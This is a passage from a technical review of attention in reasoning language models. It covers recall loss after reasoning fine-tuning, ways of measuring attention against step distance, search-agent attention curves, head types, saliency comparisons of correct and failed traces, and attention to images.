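Restoring only the values made recall worse in three of four tests across the two harder levels at 64K and 128K. Freezing the queries and keys during fine-tuning also prevented much of the damage and gave 76.4% on the test in the table. The freeze changed only which weights could learn, so it is good evidence that changes to queries and keys cause most of the loss in this model.

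Restoring the old weights is weaker evidence about what caused those changes, because it would undo harmful drift of any kind, whether or not the drift came from short-range gradients. More direct evidence comes from the attention itself. In the layer of HypeNet-5B that fine-tuning affected most, 25 of 32 heads attended to closer tokens on average than before. Zhou and colleagues chose that layer because so many of its heads had shifted. The result therefore shows that attention can become more local after fine-tuning, but not how common this is across the model.

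QK-Restore brings back the old query and key weights, which removes the harmful changes from fine-tuning but also some that help with mathematics. A variant makes the smallest change to the fine-tuned weights that restores the old match between queries and keys. It raised HypeNet-2B's MATH500 score from 33.7% to 34.2%, but recall at 128K was about 4 to 5 points lower than with full QK-Restore.

### Ordinary transformers

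A hybrid model depends on a few layers for all of its exact long-range recall, so damage to those layers matters more than it would in a transformer with full attention throughout. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three ordinary transformers and tested them on the hardest level at 64K. Qwen2.5-7B barely changed, from 98.6% to 99.4%. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 99.6% to 90.8%, and QK-Restore raised it to 93.4%. Mistral-7B fell from 81.0% to 4.8%, and QK-Restore raised it only to 5.4%.

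So ordinary transformers can lose recall too, but changes to queries and keys may not be the main reason. The Mistral result is not conclusive, because the repair in these models covered only the quarter of layers that contributed most to retrieval. Qwen2.5-3B is a larger problem for the theory. Its gradient levelled off at long distances instead of continuing to shrink exponentially. The theorem applies regardless of how many layers have full attention, so its limit should hold for Qwen2.5-3B too, and a gradient that stays level must eventually exceed that limit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many full-attention layers protect recall.

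Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports a similar loss in another full-attention model, an open model with 3 billion parameters that the company built. Late in training, the model's scores fell on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks in long texts. The developers traced the fall to an earlier stage, in which the model trained on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning data. A later stage that used examples of at most 24,000 tokens may also have contributed.

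Hugging Face solved the problem by merging the final model's weights (90%) with those of an earlier version that handled long texts well (10%). The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128K tokens. This supports the view that recall damaged by reasoning training can be restored. But because the merge changed every kind of weight, it can't show whether the query and key weights were responsible for the damage.

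*LoongRL* (2025) reports RULER scores for several of DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller open models fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. With 32K tokens of context, the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 64.5, against 86.7 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 82.0, against 92.5 for its instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek-R1 itself, which is far larger, scored 96.1.

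DeepSeek fine-tuned the base versions of the two smaller models, not the instruction-tuned ones, so these are not before-and-after measurements. The reasoning models also wrote up to 8,192 tokens before answering, which can reduce recall without any change in weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives RULER scores for models that can answer with or without a trace. Writing a trace lowered the average scores of four models by 1.7 to 4.7 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model at 32K, the score fell from 91.2 to 80.8. Some of the apparent damage from reasoning training may therefore come from writing the trace.

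*Beyond Isolated Capabilities* (Wang, Li and Zeng, 2025) found the opposite with a different test. It used the "lost in the middle" test, which puts the answer in one of 10 to 80 documents, to compare distilled models with the models DeepSeek had started from. With 80 documents, distillation raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 48.2% to 61.4% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 47.1% to 49.3%. The distilled models' accuracy also depended less on where the answer was. Without any documents, most of them did worse than the originals, so they had not simply learned more facts.

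The distilled models discussed the documents one by one before answering, which put a copy of the relevant passage closer to the answer. This may explain both results, so a model could be more accurate on this test despite weaker long-range attention. The task also needs only one relevant document, while some retrieval tests require a model to copy an arbitrary string exactly.

### Reinforcement learning

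Reinforcement learning rewards a model for generating correct answers instead of training it to imitate traces. *LoongRL* applied it to two Qwen2.5 models with inputs of roughly 16,000 tokens. In the hardest examples, the model had to follow a chain of random identifiers through a long text to find out which question to answer. The training mix also included 1,024 plain retrieval examples to preserve recall and 5,000 short mathematics problems.

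At 128K tokens, about eight times the training length, the 7-billion-parameter model's RULER score rose from 69.4 to 76.8, and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 73.6 to 79.9. The trained models had learned to plan, look up information, reason, and then recheck the information. Learning to reason apparently need not damage recall, at least when the training tasks require a model to look far back. The experiment cannot show whether reinforcement learning on mathematics alone would also leave recall intact. Whitecross and Rahimi train models to quote evidence word for word, which makes looking back an explicit part of reasoning.

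### Whether the lost recall affects reasoning

Long-context ability seems to matter for reasoning. *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (2025) compared models with the same architecture and fine-tuning data but different amounts of long-context pretraining. The models that handled long texts better before fine-tuning generally reasoned better after it, even on short problems. If reasoning training weakens that ability, it could limit its own benefits.

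QK-Restore provides a partial test of whether poor recall causes many of the hybrid models' mathematical errors. If it does, restoring recall should raise their MATH500 scores, but none of the four hybrids improved. HypeNet-9B's score fell from 39.8% to 37.6%, even though its recall on the hardest level at 256K rose by almost 20 points.

However, the mathematics test covered much shorter distances. Zhou and colleagues limited each MATH500 answer to 8,192 tokens, and even at 32K, HypeNet-9B's recall on both harder levels was still better than before fine-tuning. The repair also removed changes that helped with mathematics, and losing them could have hidden a small benefit. These experiments show that reasoning data can damage retrieval from very long prompts in some models, but they do not test whether a model loses results from its own trace.

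## Measuring attention mass against step distance

Researchers can directly measure how much an open-weight model attends to its earlier reasoning. They sum the attention weights on all the tokens in each earlier step to get that step's attention mass, then plot it against step distance, the number of steps back from the one the model is writing. The shape of the curve depends on both the model and several measurement choices.

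Models do not normally keep their attention weights. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, each head assigns a weight to about 50 million pairs of tokens, and fast implementations discard the weights after using them. Researchers therefore run the finished text through the model again and record the attention. Because the causal mask hides later tokens, a single pass reproduces the weights from every moment of writing. The rest of the procedure has six stages:

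1. Split the trace into steps, for example at blank lines, as in *Attention as a Compass* (2025).
2. Choose the writing tokens, which are the tokens whose attention counts. These can be all the tokens of the current step or only the first.
3. For each writing token, add up the weights on the tokens of each earlier step. Average these sums over the writing tokens.
4. Count the attention on sinks and on the current step separately.
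5. Average over heads and layers.
6. Plot the averages against step distance, using many traces.

*Reasoning Denoiser* scores each step by the attention mass it receives from the final answer, but notes that scores from a single trace vary with that trace's length and structure. Measuring how attention mass changes with step distance therefore takes more than one trace.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is writing step 10 of a solution. Averaged over heads and layers, 40% of its attention goes to the sink, 30% to the text of step 10 so far, and 3% to the 100-token question. The other 27% goes to the nine earlier steps, which have 50 tokens each.

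Excluding the sink and step 10, 30% of the attention remains, spread over 550 tokens. If all these tokens had the same weight, each step would receive 50/550, or 9.1%, of the remaining attention, and the question would receive 18.2%. The last column compares each part's actual share with this even share.

| Text | Step distance | Attention mass | Share of remaining mass | Multiple of even share |
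|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9 | 1 | 12% | 40% | 4.4 |
| Step 8 | 2 | 6% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Step 7 | 3 | 3% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Step 6 | 4 | 2% | 6.7% | 0.73 |
| Step 5 | 5 | 1.5% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Step 4 | 6 | 1% | 3.3% | 0.37 |
| Step 3 | 7 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.18 |
| Step 2 | 8 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.18 |
| Step 1 | 9 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.18 |
| Question | – | 3% | 10% | 0.55 |

Step 2 receives 1.7% of the remaining mass, less than a fifth of its even share. Dilution cannot explain this, because the even share already accounts for the number of competing tokens. The model favours recent text here, though the table does not show whether the model needed the older text at step 10.

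Counting the sink as part of the prompt would make the question appear to receive 43% of the attention instead of 3%. The current step also needs its own category, because its share changes as the model writes. At the first token of step 10, the step contains almost no text to attend to, so the earlier steps receive a larger share of the attention than they do fifty tokens later.

### Choices that change the curve

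Adding up the attention weights in a step favours long steps. In the example, the question and step 7 both receive 3%, but the question has twice as many tokens, so each of its tokens receives half as much on average. Real traces mix one-word steps with long paragraphs, so a sum can make a paragraph look important only because it is long.

Averaging over the tokens of a step has the opposite problem. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) averages the attention weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences. Suppose a head puts half its attention on one number. The average weight is 0.1 if the number is in a sentence of 5 tokens and 0.01 if it is in a sentence of 50 tokens, but the sum is 0.5 in both cases. A sum is therefore better for detecting whether a model retrieves a single fact, provided that researchers compare it with the attention a step of that length would receive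 anyway.

Distance can be raw or normalised for trace length. Raw distance counts steps, so a distance of 8 means the same thing in every trace. But only long traces contain steps 40 places apart, and long traces may come from harder problems. If so, the far end of a raw curve reflects harder problems, on average, than the near end.

Length-normalised distance runs from 0 for the most recent step to 1 for the oldest, whatever the length of the trace. This makes it easier to see whether models attend to the beginning of the trace. With traces of 10, 20 and 30 steps, extra attention to the first step would appear as three small bumps on a raw curve, but as one larger rise at the end of a normalised curve. However, each normalised point combines very different raw distances. The midpoint is 3 steps back when there are 5 earlier steps and 25 steps back when there are 49.

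*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* reduces the whole distribution to a single number, the attention centroid, which is the average position in the trace, weighted by attention and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The centroid makes gradual movement through a trace easy to follow. But it can mislead, because a token that splits its attention evenly between the first and last steps has a centroid near 0.5, even though none of its attention is on the middle of the trace.

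### Attention curves for search agents

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, measured attention curves for agents that answer difficult research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. A step here is one turn, in which the agent reasons, calls one or more tools and receives text from them. The curves cover three pairings of a model with a search system:

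- Qwen3.5-4B with BM25, a keyword search method
- Qwen3.5-9B with AgentIR, a search system for agents that takes their reasoning into account
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model, also with AgentIR

The researchers analysed 150 runs from each pairing and used only the first token of each stretch of reasoning as the writing token. They added up that token's attention to the reasoning and the retrieved text in each past turn, then averaged over all heads in the full-attention layers. Only a quarter of the layers use full attention, 8 of 32 in the two smaller models and 10 of 40 in the largest. The other layers carry a running state, so the curves leave out any information that reaches the current turn through them.

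For a past turn that is d turns back, out of T past turns in all, the normalised distance is:

(d − 1) / (T − 1)

Zhang and colleagues divided this range into 20 equal bins and left out any reasoning with fewer than five turns before it. The average was roughly 20 past turns, so each bin typically covers about one turn.

Retrieved text in the most recent past turn received about 10% of the attention. Retrieved text one turn further back received 1.7%, and each older turn's received close to 0.7%. Attention to the agent's own reasoning also started at about 10% and fell for the middle turns, but it rose again to about 4% for the oldest turns. The more recent half of the past turns accounted for 80% of the attention to retrieved text and 68% of the attention to reasoning.

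An agent's reasoning and the text it retrieved in the same turn are about equally far back, yet attention to the retrieved text falls much faster. Neither dilution nor distance alone explains this difference, so attention in these models apparently also depends on the kind of text.

The contrast is even larger per token. By the end of a run, retrieved text makes up over 85% of the content (averaged over a somewhat larger set of Qwen models), yet it receives less than half as much total attention as the agent's reasoning. If those proportions held throughout, an average reasoning token would receive at least 12 times as much attention as an average retrieved token.

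Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise in attention at the oldest turns as the agent returning to its initial plan and its breakdown of the question. They think an attention sink is unlikely to be the cause because they measured whole stretches of text rather than individual tokens. That argument is weak, since a sum over a stretch includes any sink inside it. A better reason to doubt a sink is that the first token of the text belongs to the system prompt, which they counted separately. The first stretch of reasoning may also be longer than later ones because the agent breaks down the question there. The sum would then rise at the oldest turn even if the attention per token did not.

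The agents' behaviour fits the U-shape. When they reopened a page, it was usually the latest or the first, and much less often one from the middle. This suggests the agents had little use for the middle pages. If so, low attention to them would be appropriate. Removing old pages from view usually raised accuracy, though not for some of the strongest models.

The three pairings also differed. The 9-billion-parameter model gave the most attention to its past reasoning, and the largest model gave the most to the latest retrieved text. All three belong to closely related families with the same layer layout, so the curves may look different in other designs.

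### What an average over heads hides

Averaging over heads can hide a successful retrieval. Suppose one head in a 32-head layer puts 0.9 of its attention on the needed token, and the other 31 put none there. The layer's mean weight on that token is 0.9/32, or 2.8%. If the model has 32 layers of this size and the other 31 put no attention on the token, the mean over all layers is 0.09%, so the average curve is close to zero at that distance even though one head retrieved the token.

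*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a DeepSeek-distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The problem was to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and write the result as Ar² + Br + C. The correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model lost the −24 and wrote that C is 0.

Averaged over all heads, attention at that point went mostly to nearby words. But one head in layer 16 gave about five times the average weight to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The researchers conclude that the model confused the vanished r³ term with the constant.

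The head may explain why the model wrote that C is 0, but not how the constant disappeared. Before making the remark about 0r³, the model had already dropped the −24 when it combined the terms into 0r³ + 6r² − 4r, an expression in which C is 0. To explain the carry-forward failure, the researchers would have to examine the attention at that earlier step.

They call the layer-16 head a reasoning-focus head. To find such heads, they measured the attention from the final answer's tokens to the reasoning trace in three distilled DeepSeek models on 100 MATH-500 problems. In each model, the ten heads with the highest totals were mostly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Few were among the top retrieval heads, which are known to copy text from earlier in the context.

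As the model writes its answer, these heads often attend first to the start of the reasoning, potentially thousands of tokens back, and then move forward through the trace, which means they are not simply favouring the nearest text. Their attention often stops near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has finished one solution and begins to check it or try another.

A high total does not always indicate this behaviour. Some heads in the first layers also gave the trace a large share of their attention because it was long, but they spread that attention almost evenly over common tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that trace length affected the middle-layer heads less.

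### Local and global heads

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, sorted attention heads by how far back they attend. They had Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, solve grade-school word problems. For each head, they multiplied the distance to every earlier token by its attention weight, summed the products, and averaged the sums over all response tokens. They classed the 30% of heads with the shortest average distance as local and the 30% with the longest as global.

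A map of the local heads' attention shows a sawtooth pattern. Within a familiar phrase, each token attends mainly to the words just before it. At the start of a new phrase, attention reaches further back and then quickly becomes local again. To track this, Li and colleagues defined the windowed average attention distance of a token:

WAAD = sum of (attention weight × min(distance, W))

The measurement used a window, W, of 10 tokens and only the local heads. Suppose a token in the middle of a phrase puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token, 0.2 on the one before that and 0.1 on a token 300 places back. Its plain average distance is 31.1, almost entirely because of the distant token. The window counts that token as only 10 places back, so the windowed average attention distance (WAAD) is 0.7 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.1. At the start of the next phrase, the weights might be 0.3 at distance 1, 0.3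 at distance 5 and 0.4 at distance 300, which gives a WAAD of 5.8.

Peaks in the WAAD show when local heads attend beyond the immediate context, but not how far, because all tokens 10 or more back count as equally distant. The peaks tended to occur where the model was less certain about the next token. Across 70 problems, the average entropy, a measure of this uncertainty, was 0.36 at the peaks and 0.24 at random positions.

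For their search-agent curves, Zhang and colleagues measured attention only at the first token of each stretch of reasoning, the kind of position where Li and colleagues saw models attend further back. Averaging over every token would probably give a steeper curve. That would not necessarily mean the model had lost access to old steps, because a model that has just looked up a number may need only the last few words to finish the phrase.

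The global heads repeatedly attend to a small number of tokens, which often introduce a definition, an intermediate result or a decision. Li and colleagues call these tokens anchors and identify them by the attention they receive from tokens 10 to 50 places later, which is still close in a long trace. The label "global" is imprecise because the average distance includes attention to the first token. A head that uses that token as an attention sink can have a very long average distance without retrieving anything.

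*Thought Anchors* covers longer distances. Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. To focus on distant connections, they counted only pairs of sentences at least four apart, and looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences.

The same heads tended to behave this way on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set. The 16 most selective heads also attended to similar sentences, with a correlation of 0.60, against 0.45 for heads chosen at random. These models therefore have some long-range attention that is selective and fairly consistent, even if most heads are local.

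The receiver heads attended mainly to sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to sentences with calculations. *Attention as a Compass* adds up the attention that each step receives from all later steps, and also finds that most of the steps with high totals involve planning or self-verification. In the AIME example from the first section, the lost term +36sinθ came from a calculation. Long-range attention to plans would not help a model carry such a term forward, though other heads may retrieve it when the model needs it.

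Attention span differs between layers as well as between heads. In the small models that *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) examined, layer 0 had an attention span of more than five steps, while layer 1 attended mainly to the previous step. This alternation continued up to layer 13, and the later layers mostly covered a wider range of steps. An average over all layers could therefore show a moderate preference for recent steps that few individual layers have.

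### Neighbouring text as a baseline

A step can receive attention because of its content or its position. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by comparing relevant text with the text next to it. It tests whether an assistant notices that a later conversation has made an earlier fact out of date. For example, a user says they cycle to work, mentions a broken leg in a later conversation, and then asks for help with commuting. Each test has a history of 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens, and only two of the conversations matter.

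In Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers measured the attention from the user's final question to each of the two relevant conversations and to the conversation right next to each one. The neighbouring conversation has almost the same position but is unrelated to the question, so any extra attention to the relevant one is probably due to its content.

When the question called for the two relevant conversations, the models attended to both clearly more than to their neighbours. While processing the newer conversation, however, their attention to the older one was weak and close to the baseline, so there was little sign that they had connected the two facts before the question. Chao and colleagues call this analysis diagnostic, not causal, and each group in it contained at most 20 examples.

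In the worked example, steps 1, 2 and 3 all receive 0.5%, so nothing suggests that the content of step 2 attracts attention. If step 2 received 1.5% instead, it would still be below its even share but have three times the mass of its neighbours. The model would then favour recent text overall while still giving step 2 extra attention.

This baseline is harder to use within a reasoning trace. Chao and colleagues filtered the other conversations to make sure they were unrelated to the fact in question, but neighbouring steps in a derivation often belong to the same calculation. If those steps are also relevant, attention to them raises the baseline and can hide a successful retrieval.

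*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares a model's attention to its real trace with a control, its attention to the same sentences in random order. If attention depends only on the trace's position, it should be similar in both cases. The difference was 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 to 15 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0 to 6 for Qwen3-0.6B, so the smallest model's attention seems to depend mostly on position. Shuffling also breaks the logic of the trace, so the difference reflects the order of the argument as well as the content of individual steps.

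### Correcting for recency

*AttnSR* (2026) applies a direct correction for recency. It is a method for training agents that uses attention to decide how much of the reward for a completed task each earlier step should get. Without a correction, the most recent steps would tend to get too much. The corrected score of a step is:

score = norm(log a) − 0.25 × norm(e^(−(x − 1)/4))

Here a is the step's relevance, measured by attention, and x is its distance from the final step. e^(−(x − 1)/4) measures closeness. It is 1 for the step just before the last, 0.78 for the one before that and 0.14 at a distance of 9. "Norm" means subtracting the average over all earlier steps and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts relevance and closeness on the same scale. A softmax then converts the scores into shares.

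The closeness term has a modest effect, and recent steps still get much larger shares than early ones. When a is set to the attention masses of steps 1 to 9 in the worked example, including the term in the formula lowers step 9's share from 42% to 32% and raises step 2's from 2.2% to 3.6%.

The numbers 0.25 and 4 are settings that the developers chose, not estimates of how biased the model is. The correction also lowers the score of every recent step, including those that deserve the attention. It is useful for distributing rewards, but it can't show how much of a curve's slope is due to bias.

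The developers also tested whether attention contains useful information beyond position. They trained one agent with rewards that increased from step to step, and compared it with *AttnSR* and with ordinary training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The success rate was 91.2% with ordinary training, 92.3% with position-based rewards and 97.1% with *AttnSR*. This suggests that attention identifies useful steps better than position does. But the position-based version also lacked *AttnSR*'s mechanism for reducing rewards when the attention signal is unreliable, so attention may not account for the whole difference.

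### Direct attention, indirect routes and relevance

A curve of attention against distance shows only direct attention. In the worked example, the model gives 0.5% of its attention to step 2 and 12% to step 9 when it writes step 10. Suppose it gave 20% of its attention to step 2 when it wrote step 9. *AttnSR* estimates indirect influence by multiplying the attention weights along a route and reducing the result by 15% for each link. In a simplified version of this calculation, the direct route from step 2 contributes about 0.4% and the route through step 9 about 1.7%. Step 2 could then affect step 10 mainly through a later step that used its result.

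These products are only rough estimates, because the effect of attention also depends on the values a head reads, and researchers dispute how well attention weights explain a model's output.

The more basic difficulty is that nearby steps are often the relevant ones. In a calculation where each step needs only the previous result, a perfect model could put all its attention on the previous step. Its curve would be as steep as possible even though it had no locality bias. A model that spread its attention evenly across all steps would have a flat curve and might perform much worse.

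With an independent record of which steps the model needs, researchers could compare attention to needed and unneeded steps at the same distance. Suppose needed steps receive 15% of the attention at a distance of 2 steps and 3% at a distance of 20, while unneeded steps receive 3% and 0.3%. Needed steps then receive 5 times as much attention as unneeded ones at the shorter distance and 10 times as much at the longer one, so the model distinguishes them better when they are far away, even though the attention they receive falls to a fifth. Whether 3% is enough for the model to use the information depends on how the attention is divided among heads.

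Long natural traces rarely come with labels showing which steps depend on which earlier ones. Comparing correct and failed attempts at the same problem can partly substitute for these labels, because both attempts should require roughly similar information. Xu and colleagues make this comparison using attention weighted by its gradient.

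## Comparing correct and failed traces

To link fading attention to errors, researchers have to show that attention falls more with step distance in failed traces than in correct ones, and the comparison is fair only between attempts at the same problem. A single curve of attention against step distance shows how a model usually attends to earlier steps, but it can't explain a failure because the curve may be the same when the model answers correctly.

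Pooling traces from different problems can produce a misleading difference in attention between correct and failed traces. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. Its traces on the easy problem are short, and early steps receive 10% of the attention in each. Its traces on the hard problem are long, and early steps receive 4% in each. Correct traces then average 9.4% and failed ones 4.6%, although attention made no difference to success on either problem.

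*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) samples several traces per problem and uses only problems with at least one correct and one wrong trace. It compares the outputs of attention heads and finds that individual failed traces can be identified well from these outputs. A head's output depends on the content of the tokens as well as the attention weights they receive, so this result does not show that the model attends to nearer text in failed traces than in correct ones.

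### Step-Saliency

Xu and colleagues designed a measure called Step-Saliency to compare correct and failed traces step by step. It starts from saliency, which is attention weighted by its effect on the prediction. In one layer, the saliency of an earlier token k for the token at position t is:

I(t, k) = average over heads of |a(t, k) · ∂L(t)/∂a(t, k)|

Here a(t, k) is the attention weight, L(t) is the loss and the fraction is the gradient of the loss. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token it wrote. The vertical bars remove the sign, so an earlier token that made the written token less likely counts as much as one that made it more likely.

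Xu and colleagues then divide each token's scores by their sum, so the scores add up to 1. Finally, they average the scores over all pairs of tokens between two steps, which gives a map with one number for each pair of steps.

A very small trace shows the calculation. It has two reasoning steps and a final answer, each two tokens long, and the model has a single head. The first token of the answer is token 5:

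| Token read | Attention weight | Gradient | Product without sign | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (step 1) | 0.10 | −2.00 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 2 (step 1) | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 (step 2) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 4 (step 2) | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 5 (answer) | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

Token 1 gets only a tenth of the attention but has the largest saliency, because the prediction depends heavily on it. Suppose token 6, the second token of the answer, has shares of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The answer's link to step 1 is then (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4, or 0.20. The answer's link to itself is (0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.2)/4, or 0.175. The second term is zero because token 5 cannot attend to token 6, which comes later.

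With similar invented shares for the other tokens, the whole map looks like this. The last row shows how the answer might read a failed trace:

| Reading step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Step 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Answer, correct trace | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Answer, failed trace | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.325 |

Two scores summarise each layer's map. Thinking self-intensity is the average link from a reasoning step to itself, which here is (0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. Summary self-intensity is the answer's link to itself, which is 0.175 in the correct trace and 0.325 in the failed one.

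### Lock-in and decay

Xu and colleagues compared correct and failed traces for the same prompts in three open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B-Preview and a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They found two patterns.

In the shallow layers, which process the text first, correct traces kept a visible link to the question and drew on several earlier steps. In failed traces, most of the saliency stayed on the current step and its neighbours, a pattern Xu and colleagues call shallow lock-in. In the deep layers, saliency on the reasoning steps faded in both correct and failed traces, but faster in the failed ones. The final answer then depended mostly on itself and the last few steps, which they call deep decay.

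They write that the two patterns "reliably separate" incorrect from correct traces, but their evidence is example maps and curves for each layer. They report neither effect sizes nor how often the scores would classify a single trace correctly.

The scores also depend on the answer's length. In the worked example's correct trace, 35% of the answer's saliency goes to the answer itself. The answer is two tokens long, so its self-intensity is 0.175, but with four tokens it would be half that. Failed traces with shorter answers would therefore seem more self-focused even if the percentage were the same.

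Longer reasoning should instead lower summary self-intensity, because it adds tokens outside the answer that can draw saliency away from the answer's own tokens. If failed traces are longer, their high self-intensity is therefore more notable. But a longer trace also spreads the answer's saliency over more tokens, which could by itself weaken the link to each early step. If the answers have similar lengths, the rise in self-intensity is thus better evidence of deep decay than the weak links are.

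A step can be important to the problem and still have a low saliency score. If the attention weight on a token is close to zero, its saliency is usually close to zero too, even if the token holds the one number the model needs. Saliency also uses the loss for the token the model wrote, even if that token is wrong. When the model wrote −468sinθ in the AIME example, saliency measured what influenced −468, not what would have led to the correct −432.

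Some traces fail even though the links between their steps stay strong. This happened in the AIME problem about the rhombus, where the model started from a wrong assumption while running with StepFlow, a repair that Xu and colleagues built on these findings. Other failures show the reverse of lock-in. *Echoes as Anchors* found that wrong answers attended significantly more than correct ones to the original question, the most distant text, at 22 of the first 32 positions.

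### Attention to an image

People can mark the part of an image that holds the answer. This gives an independent record of which information is relevant, which text traces rarely have. The image also stays in place before the trace as the text grows.

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tested three models that reason about images: Qwen3-VL-Thinking with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They gave each model 300 questions from each of MathVista (mathematics with diagrams), HallusionBench (images designed to mislead) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level science and engineering), for nine pairings of model and dataset. Annotators drew boxes around the relevant parts of each image. The researchers then measured attention at seven points from the first token of the reasoning to the last token of the answer, using the six layers in each model that best located the evidence.

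Attention to the image fell in 94.3% to 100% of samples, depending on the model and benchmark. Attention to the relevant region fell by 57% to 91% on average. Raghu and Pandev's figures show a general fall that includes the evidence, although they call the decay "evidence-specific". In all six pairings of a Qwen model with a benchmark, attention to the relevant region fell slightly less than attention to the whole image. For the smaller Qwen model on HallusionBench, the falls were 57% and 65%. The results for GLM were mixed. Dilution could produce such a fall, since attention is spread over more text at every step.

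Raghu and Pandev found that failed traces on HallusionBench gave the image less attention than correct ones throughout the reasoning. The differences between the averages were 0.75 to 1.05 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 1 means that a random correct trace attends more to the image than a random failed one about 76% of the time. This tendency is clear but too weak to diagnose individual failures.

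On MathVista, attention to the image at the first reasoning token was higher in failed traces than in correct ones, by 0.34 to 0.41 standard deviations. Later in the reasoning, it was lower in failed traces, though this difference was statistically significant only for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When attention was averaged over the whole reasoning trace, the difference disappeared in all three models.

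Each model answered each question once, so its correct and failed traces come from different questions. HallusionBench contains altered images, such as a modified map, that contradict what a model would predict. If these images caused more of the failures, they could explain part of the gap.

Low attention to the image was also linked to errors on some tasks but not others. On MMMU-Pro, confident answers with little attention to the image were wrong 15 to 40 percentage points more often than those with more attention. On MathVista, none of the confident answers with little attention were wrong. These groups typically held only two to eight answers, but the difference makes sense because once a model has copied the numbers from a diagram into its trace, it can finish the calculation without the diagram.

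### Errors despite attention

A model can also attend to the right information and still not use it. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false statement about an image, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of a model's reasoning. They tested ten open-weight models and counted only questions each model could answer without the false statement. On photographs, the models recovered from the false statement 50% of the time. With a neutral sentence in its place, they answered 94% of questions correctly.

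Lyu and colleagues then compared attention in traces that adopted the false claim with attention in those that recovered. Attention to the image did not clearly differ in 9 of 12 pairings of a model and a type of image. In the other three, it was 30% to 36% higher in recovered traces. The model MiMo-VL-7B concentrated its attention on the object in question just as strongly when it adopted the false claim as when it recovered. In two models, doubling the attention weights on the image changed the recovery rate by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points.

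The traces that ended in the false answer almost never mentioned the conflict with the image, so these models apparently looked at the image but did not check the claim against it. The attention measurements covered only the first 100 tokens after the false claim, and attention may matter more over longer distances. But the models recovered 86% of the time when the evidence was text instead of a photograph, so the form of the evidence made a large difference even without a long trace.

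Models can pay more attention to relevant information when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten models "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was a false claim. Attention to the claim was higher when the models answered wrongly, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten after controlling for the claim's length.

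### Diagnosing a single failure

Averages over many traces cannot show why one particular trace failed. That takes a closer comparison:

1. Find the first faulty step. In the AIME example, this is the line where the model adds up the sines.
2. Find every earlier step that holds the correct value. The term +36sinθ appears in the derivation and again in the summing line.
3. Generate new continuations from a point shortly before the error until one of them gets the step right.
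4. Compare the attention on each copy of the value in the failed and correct runs, and use neighbouring steps as a baseline.

The new runs have to branch off before the faulty token. If two traces are identical up to that token, the model computes the same attention in both, and only the random choice of the next token differs. Some carry-forward failures may result only from that random choice. Branching a line or two earlier lets attention differ while the text and the distances remain almost the same.

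Suppose the copy of +36sinθ receives 12% of the attention in the correct run and 3% in the failed one, while neighbouring text receives 3% in both. The failed run probably missed the term. If the term receives 12% in both runs, the model attended to it and the error came later. If it receives 3% in both, the correct run must have got the value some other way, perhaps through a few heads that the average hides.

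Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this procedure in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, using agents that do simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. Each agent's prompt contained a record of an earlier successful run on a similar task, divided into steps. For each of two models, they chose the five heads that attended most to passages known to be useful. Blocking the highest-scoring heads removed much of the benefit of the record, while blocking random heads had little effect.

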